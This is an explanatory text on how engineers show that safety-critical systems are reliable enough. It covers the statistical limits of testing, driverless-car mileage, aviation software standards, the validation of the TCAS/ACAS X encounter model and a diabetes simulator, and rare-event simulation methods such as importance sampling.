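When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 10% chance of running for another 9,000, and about a one in 1,000 chance of running for another million. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

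Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, because people usually know something about how a system was made. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterward that a system had an even chance of surviving a million hours. In their example, the person already had to give it a 46% chance before the test, so the test contributed almost nothing. Sound evidence from other sources can reduce the testing a system needs, but a developer's confidence in its own methods is not enough.

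Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), about 20 years after writing the original paper, and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the method of checking each answer could be trusted. Some requirements had also become stricter. Sizewell B's whole protection system, including its non-computer part, had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while a newer British reactor design called for 10⁻⁹. The limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can realistically collect, and Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading of their work that nobody can ever demonstrate better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

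### How many miles a driverless car would need

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to cars. It started from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

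Showing that the cars are better takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating it, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. The same 100 cars would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Measuring the rate of less serious events takes much less driving because they are more common. To show that they match the human rate of reported injuries, the cars would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes, they would need 1.6 million miles without a crash. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015, and driverless fleets have since driven far more. A low injury rate suggests a low death rate but does not establish it, because fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that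 only injure people.

Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that reduce the number of test miles required. They treated the human death rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate and changes over time; in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Their benchmark covers all American road traffic, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding motorcycles would lower the human rate and increase the miles required. The calculation also treats each death as a separate event, though one crash can kill several people.

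The cars must also be tested in the same conditions as the human drivers they are compared with. Another engineer pointed out on a mailing list that 100 cars could show an acceptable crash rate within a year, and Martyn Thomas replied that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving (Thomas, 2016, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*). If the cars drove all 275 million miles on dry suburban streets, the test would not show how they behave in snow.

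### The assumptions behind the arithmetic

Thomas's condition is that testing must be representative, meaning that situations arise with the same frequencies as in real use. For critical software, Ladkin and Littlewood hold that the frequencies must be identical. For example, some programs stop doing their normal job and enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. Records of ordinary use won't include that combination. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the program will fail there, however long it has previously run without failure.

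The system must also stay unchanged throughout the test. Daniels and Tudor apply this to the hardware as well as the software. On a strict reading, a carmaker that updates its cars every few weeks would have to restart the test after each update, so it would never complete more than a few weeks of testing.

Failures must be independent of what came before, and their rate must stay constant. Many programs break these conditions because they store information. Daniels and Tudor describe one that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Such cases also cast doubt on testing many copies at once, because a million copies that each run for an hour provide a million hours of experience but do not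 show that any copy can run for two hours.

Finally, someone must notice every failure. If observers catch only half of them, a test with no observed failures must run twice as long to support the same claim. One failure can also hide another, and a wrong output that happens to do no harm may never be logged.

### Why "proven in use" claims usually fail

Companies often want to use existing software in a safety-critical system based on its record. IEC 61508 calls such software "proven in use". Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case, in which a client wants to run critical software on an operating system that has logged about 100 million hours without a failure of a certain safety function. By the 3/r rule, the function's failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, comfortably within safety integrity level 3.

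Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started, so the relevant input is the whole sequence of events from start-up to shut-down, including their timing. Hardly any of these sequences will have occurred twice in the log, and the client can't show that the new use will repeat the old ones. Start-ups don't all begin from the same state either. Linux, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared to help it generate random numbers.

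An application can also depend on its surroundings in ways its developers do not know about. The developer of one moderately critical program told assessors that it did not use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch because software carried over from Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's faster flight path.

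The textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* rules out applying test results to a slightly different use with only slightly less confidence, because a small change of input can send a program down an entirely different path. That seems too strict for modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial projects in which later use confirmed predictions from testing. An overlooked situation that arises once in a million hours hardly matters if the target is one failure in 1,000 hours, but it can make the system 100 times too dangerous if the target is one in 100 million.

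The method suits some software, such as a reactor protection system that starts from the same state each time, responds to a few minutes of readings, and then resets. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that engineers can treat each of its responses as a separate trial, provided they prove that nothing carries over from one to the next.

### What standards accept instead

Aviation authorities faced this problem when computers took over the flight controls of airliners. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had nevertheless certified.

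Authorities rely mainly on development assurance. In civil aviation the standard is DO-178C, a light revision in 2011 of DO-178B from 1992. It sets software levels from A (highest) to E according to how serious a failure would be, and higher levels require more evidence. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the A320 rule that allowed reverse thrust only if the landing gear on both sides was compressed, three tests would be enough. The software should allow reverse thrust when both sides are compressed, but not when only the left or only the right is.

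A developer who meets all the objectives for level A cannot claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, or any other figure. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that the available methods of predicting one did not give trustworthy results. The software parts of IEC 61508 also recommend techniques instead of requiring measurements, even though each safety integrity level stands for a range of failure rates. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that a safety function must meet such a rate but nobody has to demonstrate it for the software the function depends on. They know of very few cases where anyone has done this adequately.

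### Does a good process make software safe enough?

Littlewood and Strigini objected to this arrangement in 1993. They thought aviation required a very low failure probability and, because nobody could prove that a system met it, accepted an insufficient method instead. Careful development probably reduces failures, but nobody has established by how much. In 2011 they were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices showed about a system's reliability.

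A development method's good record gives only limited assurance about its next system. Suppose a method has produced ten systems, all reliable enough. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should put the chance that the next one is also reliable enough at 11/12, using the formula (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), where n is the number of successes so far without a failure. That leaves a 1/12 chance that it falls short, which is large for a system that may fail only once in a billion hours. Few methods have produced even ten systems that anyone has confirmed to be that reliable.

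Littlewood and Strigini still regard good practice as evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, which differs from evidence that it fails at some low rate. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby later found a way to use this evidence for a system with a complex main channel and a backup simple enough that it might be perfect. In the textbook chapter's illustration, testing supports a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the main channel, and an assessor puts the chance that the backup is imperfect at 10⁻³. Multiplying these gives 10⁻⁶. The assessor must then add the chance that something defeats both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. British nuclear practice allows no claim below 10⁻⁵ for that chance, so the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the shared causes.

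Daniels and Tudor defend development assurance by citing aviation's record. By 2021, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service and DO-178B was nearly 30 years old. They write that nobody had yet attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that was developed under the standard and failed to meet its requirements.

The 3/r rule gives a rough idea of how strong this record is. If jets had flown 75 million hours in each of 30 years, the total would be 2.25 billion hours, and the confidence bound on such losses would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The true total is smaller, because the fleet used to be smaller and many older jets carried software that predated the standard. Still, the result is remarkably good for all the software on an aircraft together. It describes the average outcome of many programs, written mostly by experienced companies that changed their designs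 gradually and kept pilots on board to deal with failures. The record therefore supports using the same process for another airliner of a familiar kind, but it gives much less support to a company that follows the process for the first time or applies it to a machine with no pilot.

The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor count the Warsaw overrun among these. Another A320 overran the runway in São Paulo in 2007 after the pilot pulled only one of the two thrust levers into reverse. Under the requirements, neither reverser could deploy until both levers were in idle or reverse. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after faulty sensor readings led the software to push the nose down, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor conclude that requirements are now the weakest part of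 aviation software.

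## Deciding whether a model of the environment can be trusted

Simulations run quickly, so they can cover periods of flying too long for real tests. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) reported that a parallel computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory could run several million simulated encounters between aircraft within hours. An aircraft under American air traffic control has such an encounter about once every 48 flight hours, so three million of them represent 144 million hours of flying, nearly two years of the world's jet traffic. But these hours count as evidence only if the simulated aircraft behave like real ones. Aviation regulators decided that the simulated aircraft were realistic enough for testing collision-avoidance systems.

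### TCAS and ACAS X

The United States required TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, on large airliners after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Planned routes and altitudes keep most aircraft apart, controllers separate those that come near each other, and TCAS is the last layer of protection if both fail.

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. In a simplified version described by Katz and colleagues, the system extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot reacts after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest instruction that gives enough. If a descent at 1,500 feet per minute would leave the required 400 feet between the aircraft, TCAS will not order one at 2,500.

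The rules became hard to change, and as traffic grew they produced too many unnecessary alerts. The designers of ACAS X replaced them with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. They assigned a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to an instruction to the pilot. The computer works backwards in time from the collision, and for each earlier situation it averages the penalties of what might happen next, weighted by probability. In flight, the system looks up the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. ACAS X therefore depends on two models, one that its designers used to calculate the table and another, the encounter model, that they used to test the result.

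### Building the encounter model

The research organisation MITRE developed the first American encounter model in 1984, using 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites. The model represented only vertical motion. Its international successors added horizontal motion but allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre in each dimension, although radar tracks showed that real aircraft often made several.

Lincoln Laboratory started again with much more data. For *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008), Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues used recordings from more than 120 radars between December 2007 and August 2008, covering about 24 million flight hours. A coarse search found 5.2 million possible encounters. The team applied stricter tests of distance and data quality, and removed pairs in which neither aircraft was under air traffic control. It also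 removed formation flights, landings on parallel runways and encounters in special airspace, such as military training areas, because aircraft in these situations were often close together on purpose. That left 411,867 encounters.

The model describes each encounter between two aircraft with sixteen variables, including the altitude band, the type of airspace, the speeds of both aircraft, the angle at which they approach each other and the distance by which they miss. It covers the 40 seconds before the closest approach and the 10 seconds after it.

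The variables depend on one another. Aircraft rarely climb fast and turn sharply at the same time, so a program that chose the two rates separately would create unrealistic flights. The team used a Bayesian network, a set of probability tables in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. To create an encounter, the program first draws an altitude band, then draws a type of airspace using the frequencies recorded in that band. Between 1,000 and 3,000 feet above the ground, about 11% of encounters took place in the controlled airspace around the busiest airports, so when the program has drawn that band, it chooses that airspace about 11% of the time. It continues with the other variables until it has a complete starting situation.

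A second network updates the aircraft's motion every second by drawing new climb and turn rates, with probabilities that depend on the current rates. An aircraft that is climbing steadily will probably still be climbing a second later, but it may level off.

A network with fewer connections has fewer probabilities to estimate from the same data. In a related model, a fully connected network would have needed more than 7.6 million probabilities, too many to estimate from the radar records. The network that best fitted the data needed 9,296. The team also added one to every count, so that an aircraft in the model could occasionally make a change that the radars had never recorded. The probability of such a change is set by convention rather than measured.

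Encounters without air traffic control need a separate model. When a controller is involved, the two flight paths are related, because the controller has usually told at least one pilot to act in response to the other aircraft. Two private pilots who rely on their eyes may come close by chance, so the *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* generates each path independently. Balloons and gliders need a third model, because they do not fly like powered aircraft and many carry no transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's altitude and identity to radar.

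### Comparing the model with real flights

A model usually reproduces the numbers that went into it, so a better check uses something its builders left out. Kochenderfer and colleagues checked how often the two aircraft crossed in altitude during an encounter, because TCAS works differently when they do and the model had no variable for it. Crossings made up 12.46% of the recorded encounters and 11.42% of 10,000 simulated ones. Slow approaches, in which the aircraft are already close 40 seconds beforehand, are known to make TCAS less effective. They made up 0.34% of the recorded encounters and 0.56% of the simulated ones. The team regarded these results as realistic, which is reasonable for common situations, but the model produced slow approaches about 65% too often.

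Flight tests checked the rest of the simulation, including sensors and pilots. While developing ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, engineers flew 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft. Even if all 279 had been representative and gone perfectly, the engineers could have concluded from the 3/r rule only that the system failed in fewer than about 1% of encounters. Katz and colleagues explain that the flights were meant instead to give engineers data for correcting the simulation tools. They also revealed performance problems and pilots' objections to some of the alerts.

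Pilots then flew with ACAS Xa in unscripted operation across the United States for nine months. This evaluation still led to changes in the logic that warns of nearby traffic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. So years of simulation had missed some problems, but a trial with pilots on board could reveal them safely.

The simulated pilots were probably the weakest part of the model. The standard assumption is that they react to a first instruction after five seconds and accelerate at a fixed rate. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites an analysis of 80,955 encounters near large American airports in which pilots followed the first instruction to climb or descend only 62% of the time. In a survey, the most common reason pilots gave for not following an instruction was that they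 could see the other aircraft. In the study's own simulations, ignored instructions contributed far more to the remaining danger than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa.

The same study found a mistake in the usual way of allowing for altimeter errors. Analysts had simulated each encounter with perfect altimeters and then adjusted the final separation. But a small error at the start can trigger a different series of instructions, and the aircraft may then pass at a very different distance. Simulations that included the errors from the beginning often gave a higher probability of a near mid-air collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other). The underestimate was consistently larger for a development version of ACAS Xa, possibly because its designers had tuned it using the flawed estimates. The study used artificial encounters, not the mix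 found in any real airspace, so it does not show how much the error matters in practice.

### What an error in the model can hide

A simple inequality shows how much a mismatch between model and world could matter. Let d be the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to any event and the event's real probability. A failure of the system is one such event, so:

real failure probability ≤ modelled failure probability + d

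Suppose a simulation gives one failure in a million encounters and d is 0.001. The real probability could then be as high as 0.001001, about a thousand times the simulated figure. Running more simulations would make the simulated figure more precise but would not change d.

For the encounter model, the share of crossings differs by about one percentage point, which is too much to be chance, so d is at least about 0.01 per encounter. Even if d is only 0.01, a system that never failed in simulation could still fail in one real encounter in a hundred.

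More radar data would help, but not nearly enough. With 411,867 encounters, the true share of crossings is uncertain by about a tenth of a percentage point either way. The laboratory would need about 400 million billion encounters to know this share to within one part in a billion. And d covers every event that could occur, not only crossings.

The radar data also cannot rule out events that the radars never recorded. By the 3/r rule, an event absent from 24 million flight hours could still happen as often as once in eight million hours, or about nine times a year across the world's jets. Lowering that limit to once in a billion hours would take more than 90 years of radar recordings without the event, and the aircraft would have changed by then.

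### Why regulators could still rely on it

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the missing probability falls on situations where the system fails. Engineers often know enough to rule this case out. If crossings are one percentage point more common than in the model, and the system fails in one crossing in a thousand, the extra failure probability is about one in 100,000, while the bound is one in 100.

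Physics provides much of this knowledge. An airliner can't stop or reverse, and within 50 seconds it can reach only a limited region of sky. If a radar point implied a climb faster than 5,000 feet per minute or a turn faster than 10 degrees per second, the laboratory's software discarded it as an error. An encounter that falls between two recorded ones is therefore unlikely to differ from them in an unexpected way. Because there are few variables, it is also practical to vary each one deliberately and look for combinations that cause trouble.

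The behaviour being modelled must also be fairly stable. In aviation it is, because of training, flight rules and air traffic control, but it still changes. Kochenderfer and colleagues rebuilt the American model partly because regional jets had become common and airliners had started flying closer together vertically at high altitude. The laboratory updated it again in 2018, using 5.8 million encounters.

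The model could be trusted mainly because it had to support only a modest claim. The claim is that ACAS X makes mid-air collisions less likely, not that they will happen less than once in a billion hours. Regulators measure this with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If the model makes all near-collisions twice as common as they really are, both probabilities double and the error cancels.

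Other errors in the model have a smaller effect on the estimated risk. Suppose a system leaves 5% of near-collisions unresolved in simple encounters and 20% in crossings. If the model assumes that crossings account for 10% of the near-collisions that would happen without the system, the estimated share left unresolved is 6.5% overall. If crossings actually account for 20%, the share left unresolved is 8%, so the system still prevents more than nine in ten near-collisions.

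Earlier simulations estimated that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and their pilots follow it. Even if the first figure were only 4, fitting TCAS would be far better than leaving it out. But some errors in the model could change that conclusion, because a collision-avoidance system can also turn a harmless encounter into a dangerous one, for example by telling a pilot to descend towards an aircraft that would have passed below. Harmless encounters greatly outnumber dangerous ones, so the model has to represent them well too.

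The encounter model also cannot be trusted for encounters outside the range of its data. The team left out encounters less than 1,000 feet above the ground, because TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend there. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet over Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS worked as designed, and good results from the encounter model would not have shown whether such a collision was likely.

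The records also included few, if any, uncrewed aircraft, and Kochenderfer and colleagues warned against assuming that these would encounter other traffic in the same way as crewed aircraft. Developers have had to collect new evidence. In April 2026, Sampson's *Reliable Robotics flight tests validate detect and avoid capability for uncrewed aircraft* reported that Reliable Robotics had finished tests for the FAA of a system based on ACAS X and meant for large uncrewed aircraft near airports. The tests included scripted encounters around an airport in Hollister, California. The company shared its data with the committees that write the standards, according to *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

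### A simulator in place of animal trials

In a similar case from medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2008 accepted a computer simulator from the Universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin controllers. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and these controllers work out the dose from a glucose sensor and deliver it through a pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, so developers used to test new controllers on animals before people.

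*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) who differ in properties such as how strongly their bodies respond to insulin. Equations calculate how glucose and insulin move through each patient's body after a meal, and other programs add the errors of real glucose sensors and the limits of real insulin pumps. The researchers derived the equations from detailed measurements of 204 healthy people after a meal, then adapted the equations to diabetes.

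The simulator shares several advantages with the encounter model. Physiology limits how fast glucose can rise or fall, a fairly small set of equations describes the process, and the researchers could compare the results with patients' measurements after meals. The regulator also needed only a test that was at least as useful as an animal trial for deciding whether a small, supervised trial on people could begin, not an exact prediction of what would happen to a patient. Animals respond to insulin differently from people, and a laboratory cannot easily assemble 300 animals that vary as patients do.

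The acceptance covered only that decision. Kovatchev and colleagues treated simulation as a test a controller must pass before clinical trials, not as a replacement for them. The first version, from 2008, also had gaps that mattered for safety. Its developers later changed how it represents low blood sugar and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar when it falls too far. A controller that looked safe in the 2008 version could have behaved differently in a patient with low blood sugar, the condition doctors most wanted to avoid. Staff in a supervised trial could notice falling blood sugar and give the patient glucose, but someone asleep at home would have had much less protection.

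### How the decision determines the evidence

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for models of medical devices, sets out how to decide how much evidence a model needs. Engineers first write down the question they want to answer and exactly how they will use the model to answer it. They then judge how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The standard combines these two judgments into "model risk", and the greater this risk, the stronger the evidence for the model must be.

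A company might use a model of an artificial heart valve to choose which of three designs to test in the laboratory. If the model is wrong, the company loses time, so a rough comparison with earlier valves may be enough. If the company used the same model instead of the laboratory test, an error could let a valve that breaks reach patients, so the model would have to agree much more closely with experiments on similar valves under similar pressures.

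NASA wrote its own standard for models, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch, and engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to its heat-resistant tiles. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the tests Crater was based on. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because the program had overestimated the damage from small pieces. Nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece so far outside the test data, so no estimate from Crater, high or low, could settle how badly the tiles were damaged.

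The weakness of a decision-based rule is that the people who want to use a model often also judge how much depends on it. A company can describe simulation as one piece of evidence among several even when the other evidence is too weak to change the decision. A regulator can test this by asking what the company would do if the simulation had produced the opposite result.

### Where driving simulators fall short

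A driving simulator has some of the same advantages, since physics also governs how a car brakes and turns. The main difficulties are simulating what the car perceives and how other people react, and accounting for what nobody thought to include.

Aircraft mostly get each other's positions from transponders, whose errors have known limits. For example, the standards for TCAS and ACAS X require altimeters to be accurate to within 135 feet at sea level 99.7% of the time. There is no comparable figure for how often a camera-based system will misclassify a wet road as a clear one, because the rate depends on the light, the road surface and the software that interprets the image.

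Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap between simulation and reality with a small model car on indoor tracks. They copied the car and the tracks into a simulator and ran the same driving software in the simulator and on the real car. One driving program used a depth sensor to detect obstacles and plan a route around them. On a track with an obstacle on a bend and another just after it, this program failed in four of eight real runs and in none of eight simulated ones.

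With so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 13. But the researchers then repeated the experiment, giving the program the true positions of the obstacles so that it didn't have to detect them. It succeeded in all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. So the failures came from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data were too clean.

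The other program steered directly from camera images. On the difficult track it completed all five real runs but failed all five simulated ones, while in an unfamiliar room it failed all three real runs but completed all three simulated ones. An engineer therefore couldn't correct the simulator by assuming that it was always too easy or always too hard. The results matched the real runs much better when the researchers drove the real car and added virtual obstacles to its camera images or depth readings. With this mixed method, the first program failed four of eight runs, as it had in reality, and the second matched its real successes and failures.

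These experiments used a toy-sized car with simple software, so their failure counts do not apply to a commercial driverless taxi. Commercial simulators are also much more detailed. But the experiments show that even a careful simulation of one room can wrongly predict how the car behaves there, and a city is much harder to simulate.

A model of the environment is also harder to trust when it has to predict how people will react. The encounter model covers less than a minute, during which most pilots fly much as they would have done anyway, but drivers and pedestrians continually respond to one another. If a driverless car edges into a line of traffic, the driver behind may brake, accelerate or hoot, and the car's next move depends on which. A simulator that replays recorded traffic cannot show how that driver would respond, because the recorded driver was reacting to something else. Programmers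 can simulate drivers who react, but they then have to show that real people would react the same way. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, only one compared how people drive in a real vehicle and in a virtual one.

The review also found that 107 studies compared what sensors or perception software detected and 96 compared the vehicle's behaviour or path, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Realistic images can help find software faults, but they do not show that a car which avoids pedestrians in the simulator will avoid them on the street.

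Finally, the simulator cannot contain situations its builders never imagined. Engineers can respond by having a program search for anything that makes the car crash. In Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), the researcher Anthony Corso said that in a city "you can always find some pathological situation that's going to cause a crash". Finding one therefore does not prove the car is unsafe. Engineers also need to know how often the situation occurs, and estimating that requires a trusted model of the environment, which they do not have.

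These gaps are more serious for a driverless car because it is not a backup. For its maker to show that it causes no more than one death in ten million hours, everything the simulator omits or gets wrong must add less than that. Nobody has shown this for a driving simulator. An automatic emergency brake is closer to ACAS X, since a human is already driving and the brake only has to prevent more crashes than it causes. A simulator may well be good enough to show that it does, or to compare two versions of the same software, long before it is good enough to support a claim about the death rate.

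### A checklist for judging a model

Someone who has to accept or reject evidence from a model can ask:

1. Which decision will the model support, and who could be hurt if it is wrong? The answer should be in writing before anyone sees the results.
2. What did the builders leave out? They should be able to list the places, speeds, weather and types of user that the model does not cover, and provide other evidence for each.
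3. How old are the data, and has anything changed since? A new type of vehicle or a new traffic rule can make an accurate model out of date.
4. Which of its predictions have the builders compared with observations they did not use to build it? Agreement on average values is weak evidence about rare events.
5. Would the decision stay the same if every known discrepancy counted against the system? If not, the builders need to explain why the discrepancies are harmless.
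6. What limits the cases that nobody has observed? Physical laws are the best answer, and rules that people reliably follow are the next best. "We have never seen it" is a poor one unless the records are very long.
7. Do the simulated people and sensors make realistic mistakes from the start of each run? Adding the errors afterwards can miss their consequences.
8. Has an independent group reached the same conclusion with another simulator? Different simulators have given different results for the same driver-assistance system.
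9. Who will compare the model with real use after approval? TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report whenever they tell a pilot to manoeuvre, so regulators can check what happened. A model without such a source of corrections deserves less trust each year.

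## Estimating rare failures by simulation

Once engineers have a model they trust, the simplest way to estimate how often a system will fail is to draw situations at random, with the frequencies the model gives them, and count the failures. This is plain random simulation, or Monte Carlo simulation. For a failure probability p, N runs produce about Np failures, give or take √(Np), so the typical relative error is:

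√(Np) ÷ Np = 1 ÷ √(Np)

Estimating the failure probability p with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. If p is 10⁻⁹, engineers need about 10¹¹ runs to see 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in general form, stating that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² runs.

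A computer that simulates a million aircraft encounters an hour would take 11 years to simulate 10¹¹ of them. Simulators for road vehicles can be much slower. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 simulated runs of a driverless truck took 26 hours. At that speed, 10¹¹ runs would take 150,000 years, or 150 years on a thousand machines.

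### Importance sampling

Nearly all of these runs are uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by drawing dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Engineers weight each failure by the probability of its situation under the model, divided by the probability with which they drew it. The estimated probability of failure is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

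For example, suppose a collision-avoidance system can fail in only two kinds of encounter:

| Encounter | How often it occurs | How often the system then fails | Failures per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late turn | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sudden climb | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All others | The rest | Never | 0 |

The true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Engineers who don't know this run 1,000 simulations, half with late turns and half with sudden climbs. Each kind is now 5,000 times more common than in the model, so each failure has a weight of 1/5,000. The engineers see about 50 failures in late turns and 200 in sudden climbs, and calculate:

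250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

The typical error is between 5% and 6%. Plain simulation would need almost seven million runs to do as well.

### How a failure can go missing

Suppose the engineers know about late turns but have never thought about sudden climbs. They simulate late turns in 90% of their 1,000 runs and draw the rest with ordinary frequencies. They see about 90 failures, each with a weight of 1/9,000, and report a failure probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of about 10%, although the true probability is five times higher.

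The engineers have almost no chance of noticing this, because a sudden climb would occur in only about one such study in 100, and would lead to a failure in only one study in 250. That failure would have a weight of 10 and would raise the estimate to about 0.01, which is 200 times too high. The average over many studies would be correct, but the engineers carry out only one.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the basic rule that every possible failure must have some chance of being drawn. The engineers in the example followed this rule and still got a misleading answer. The survey also treats large weights as a sign of a poorly chosen sampling distribution, but that sign would be absent in 249 out of 250 studies here, because every failure would have the same small weight. *Rare Event Estimation via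 Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to failures of language models, calls this problem "under-coverage" and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the runs produce many more failures than before.

Plain simulation offers a partial check. In 100,000 ordinary runs, sudden climbs would cause four failures on average, and the engineers would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one. For a failure probability near 10⁻⁹, this check would take billions of runs, so engineers have to rely more on their choice of situations to simulate.

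### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, in their correct proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so one run would be enough to find it. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, but the cross-entropy method approaches the ideal in steps. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes these steps as a sequence of increasingly rare regions, each closer to failure than the last.

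Suppose a system fails when a sensor reading is more than six standard deviations too high, and the model describes the sensor's errors with a normal (bell-shaped) curve. The failure probability is then about 10⁻⁹. Engineers draw 1,000 errors and see no failures. The 100 closest to failure, which are the largest, average about 1.8 standard deviations, so the engineers move the centre of their sampling curve from 0 to 1.8 and draw another 1,000. They again keep the largest 100, weight each by its probability under the original curve, and move the centre to the weighted average, about 3.3. Two more rounds move it to 4.8 and then 6.2.

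More than half of the draws now cause a failure. A final 1,000 draws, weighted as before, give an estimate of the failure probability with an error of about 8%. The whole procedure takes 5,000 runs, while plain simulation would need about 150 billion.

The method can still miss failures. If the system also failed when a reading was six standard deviations too low, the engineers would report half the true probability, because a curve centred on 6.2 would almost never produce such a reading. A mixture of curves can cover several kinds of failure if the early rounds come close to each kind.

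Long simulations are also difficult because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If the engineers make each second of a 50-second encounter only 1.5 times less likely than the model does, the weight is 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) found that existing methods did not scale to long sequences of decisions in complicated environments. They let the sampling depend on the situation at each moment, so that the simulator adds a disturbance only where it matters.

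Multilevel splitting doesn't require choosing a curve. Engineers estimate how often simulated aircraft come within, say, a mile of each other, then how often those encounters continue to within half a mile, and so on. At each stage, they copy the closest encounters, vary them slightly, and continue the simulation from there. Nine successive one-in-ten chances multiply to 10⁻⁹, and a few thousand runs can estimate each one well. However, if none of the early close encounters involved a sudden climb, the later stages may never produce one.

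### Adaptive stress testing

Developers often want to see how a system fails before they estimate how often it does. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, to search for the most likely failure. The program acts as the system's opponent, choosing a disturbance at each moment of the simulation, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft.

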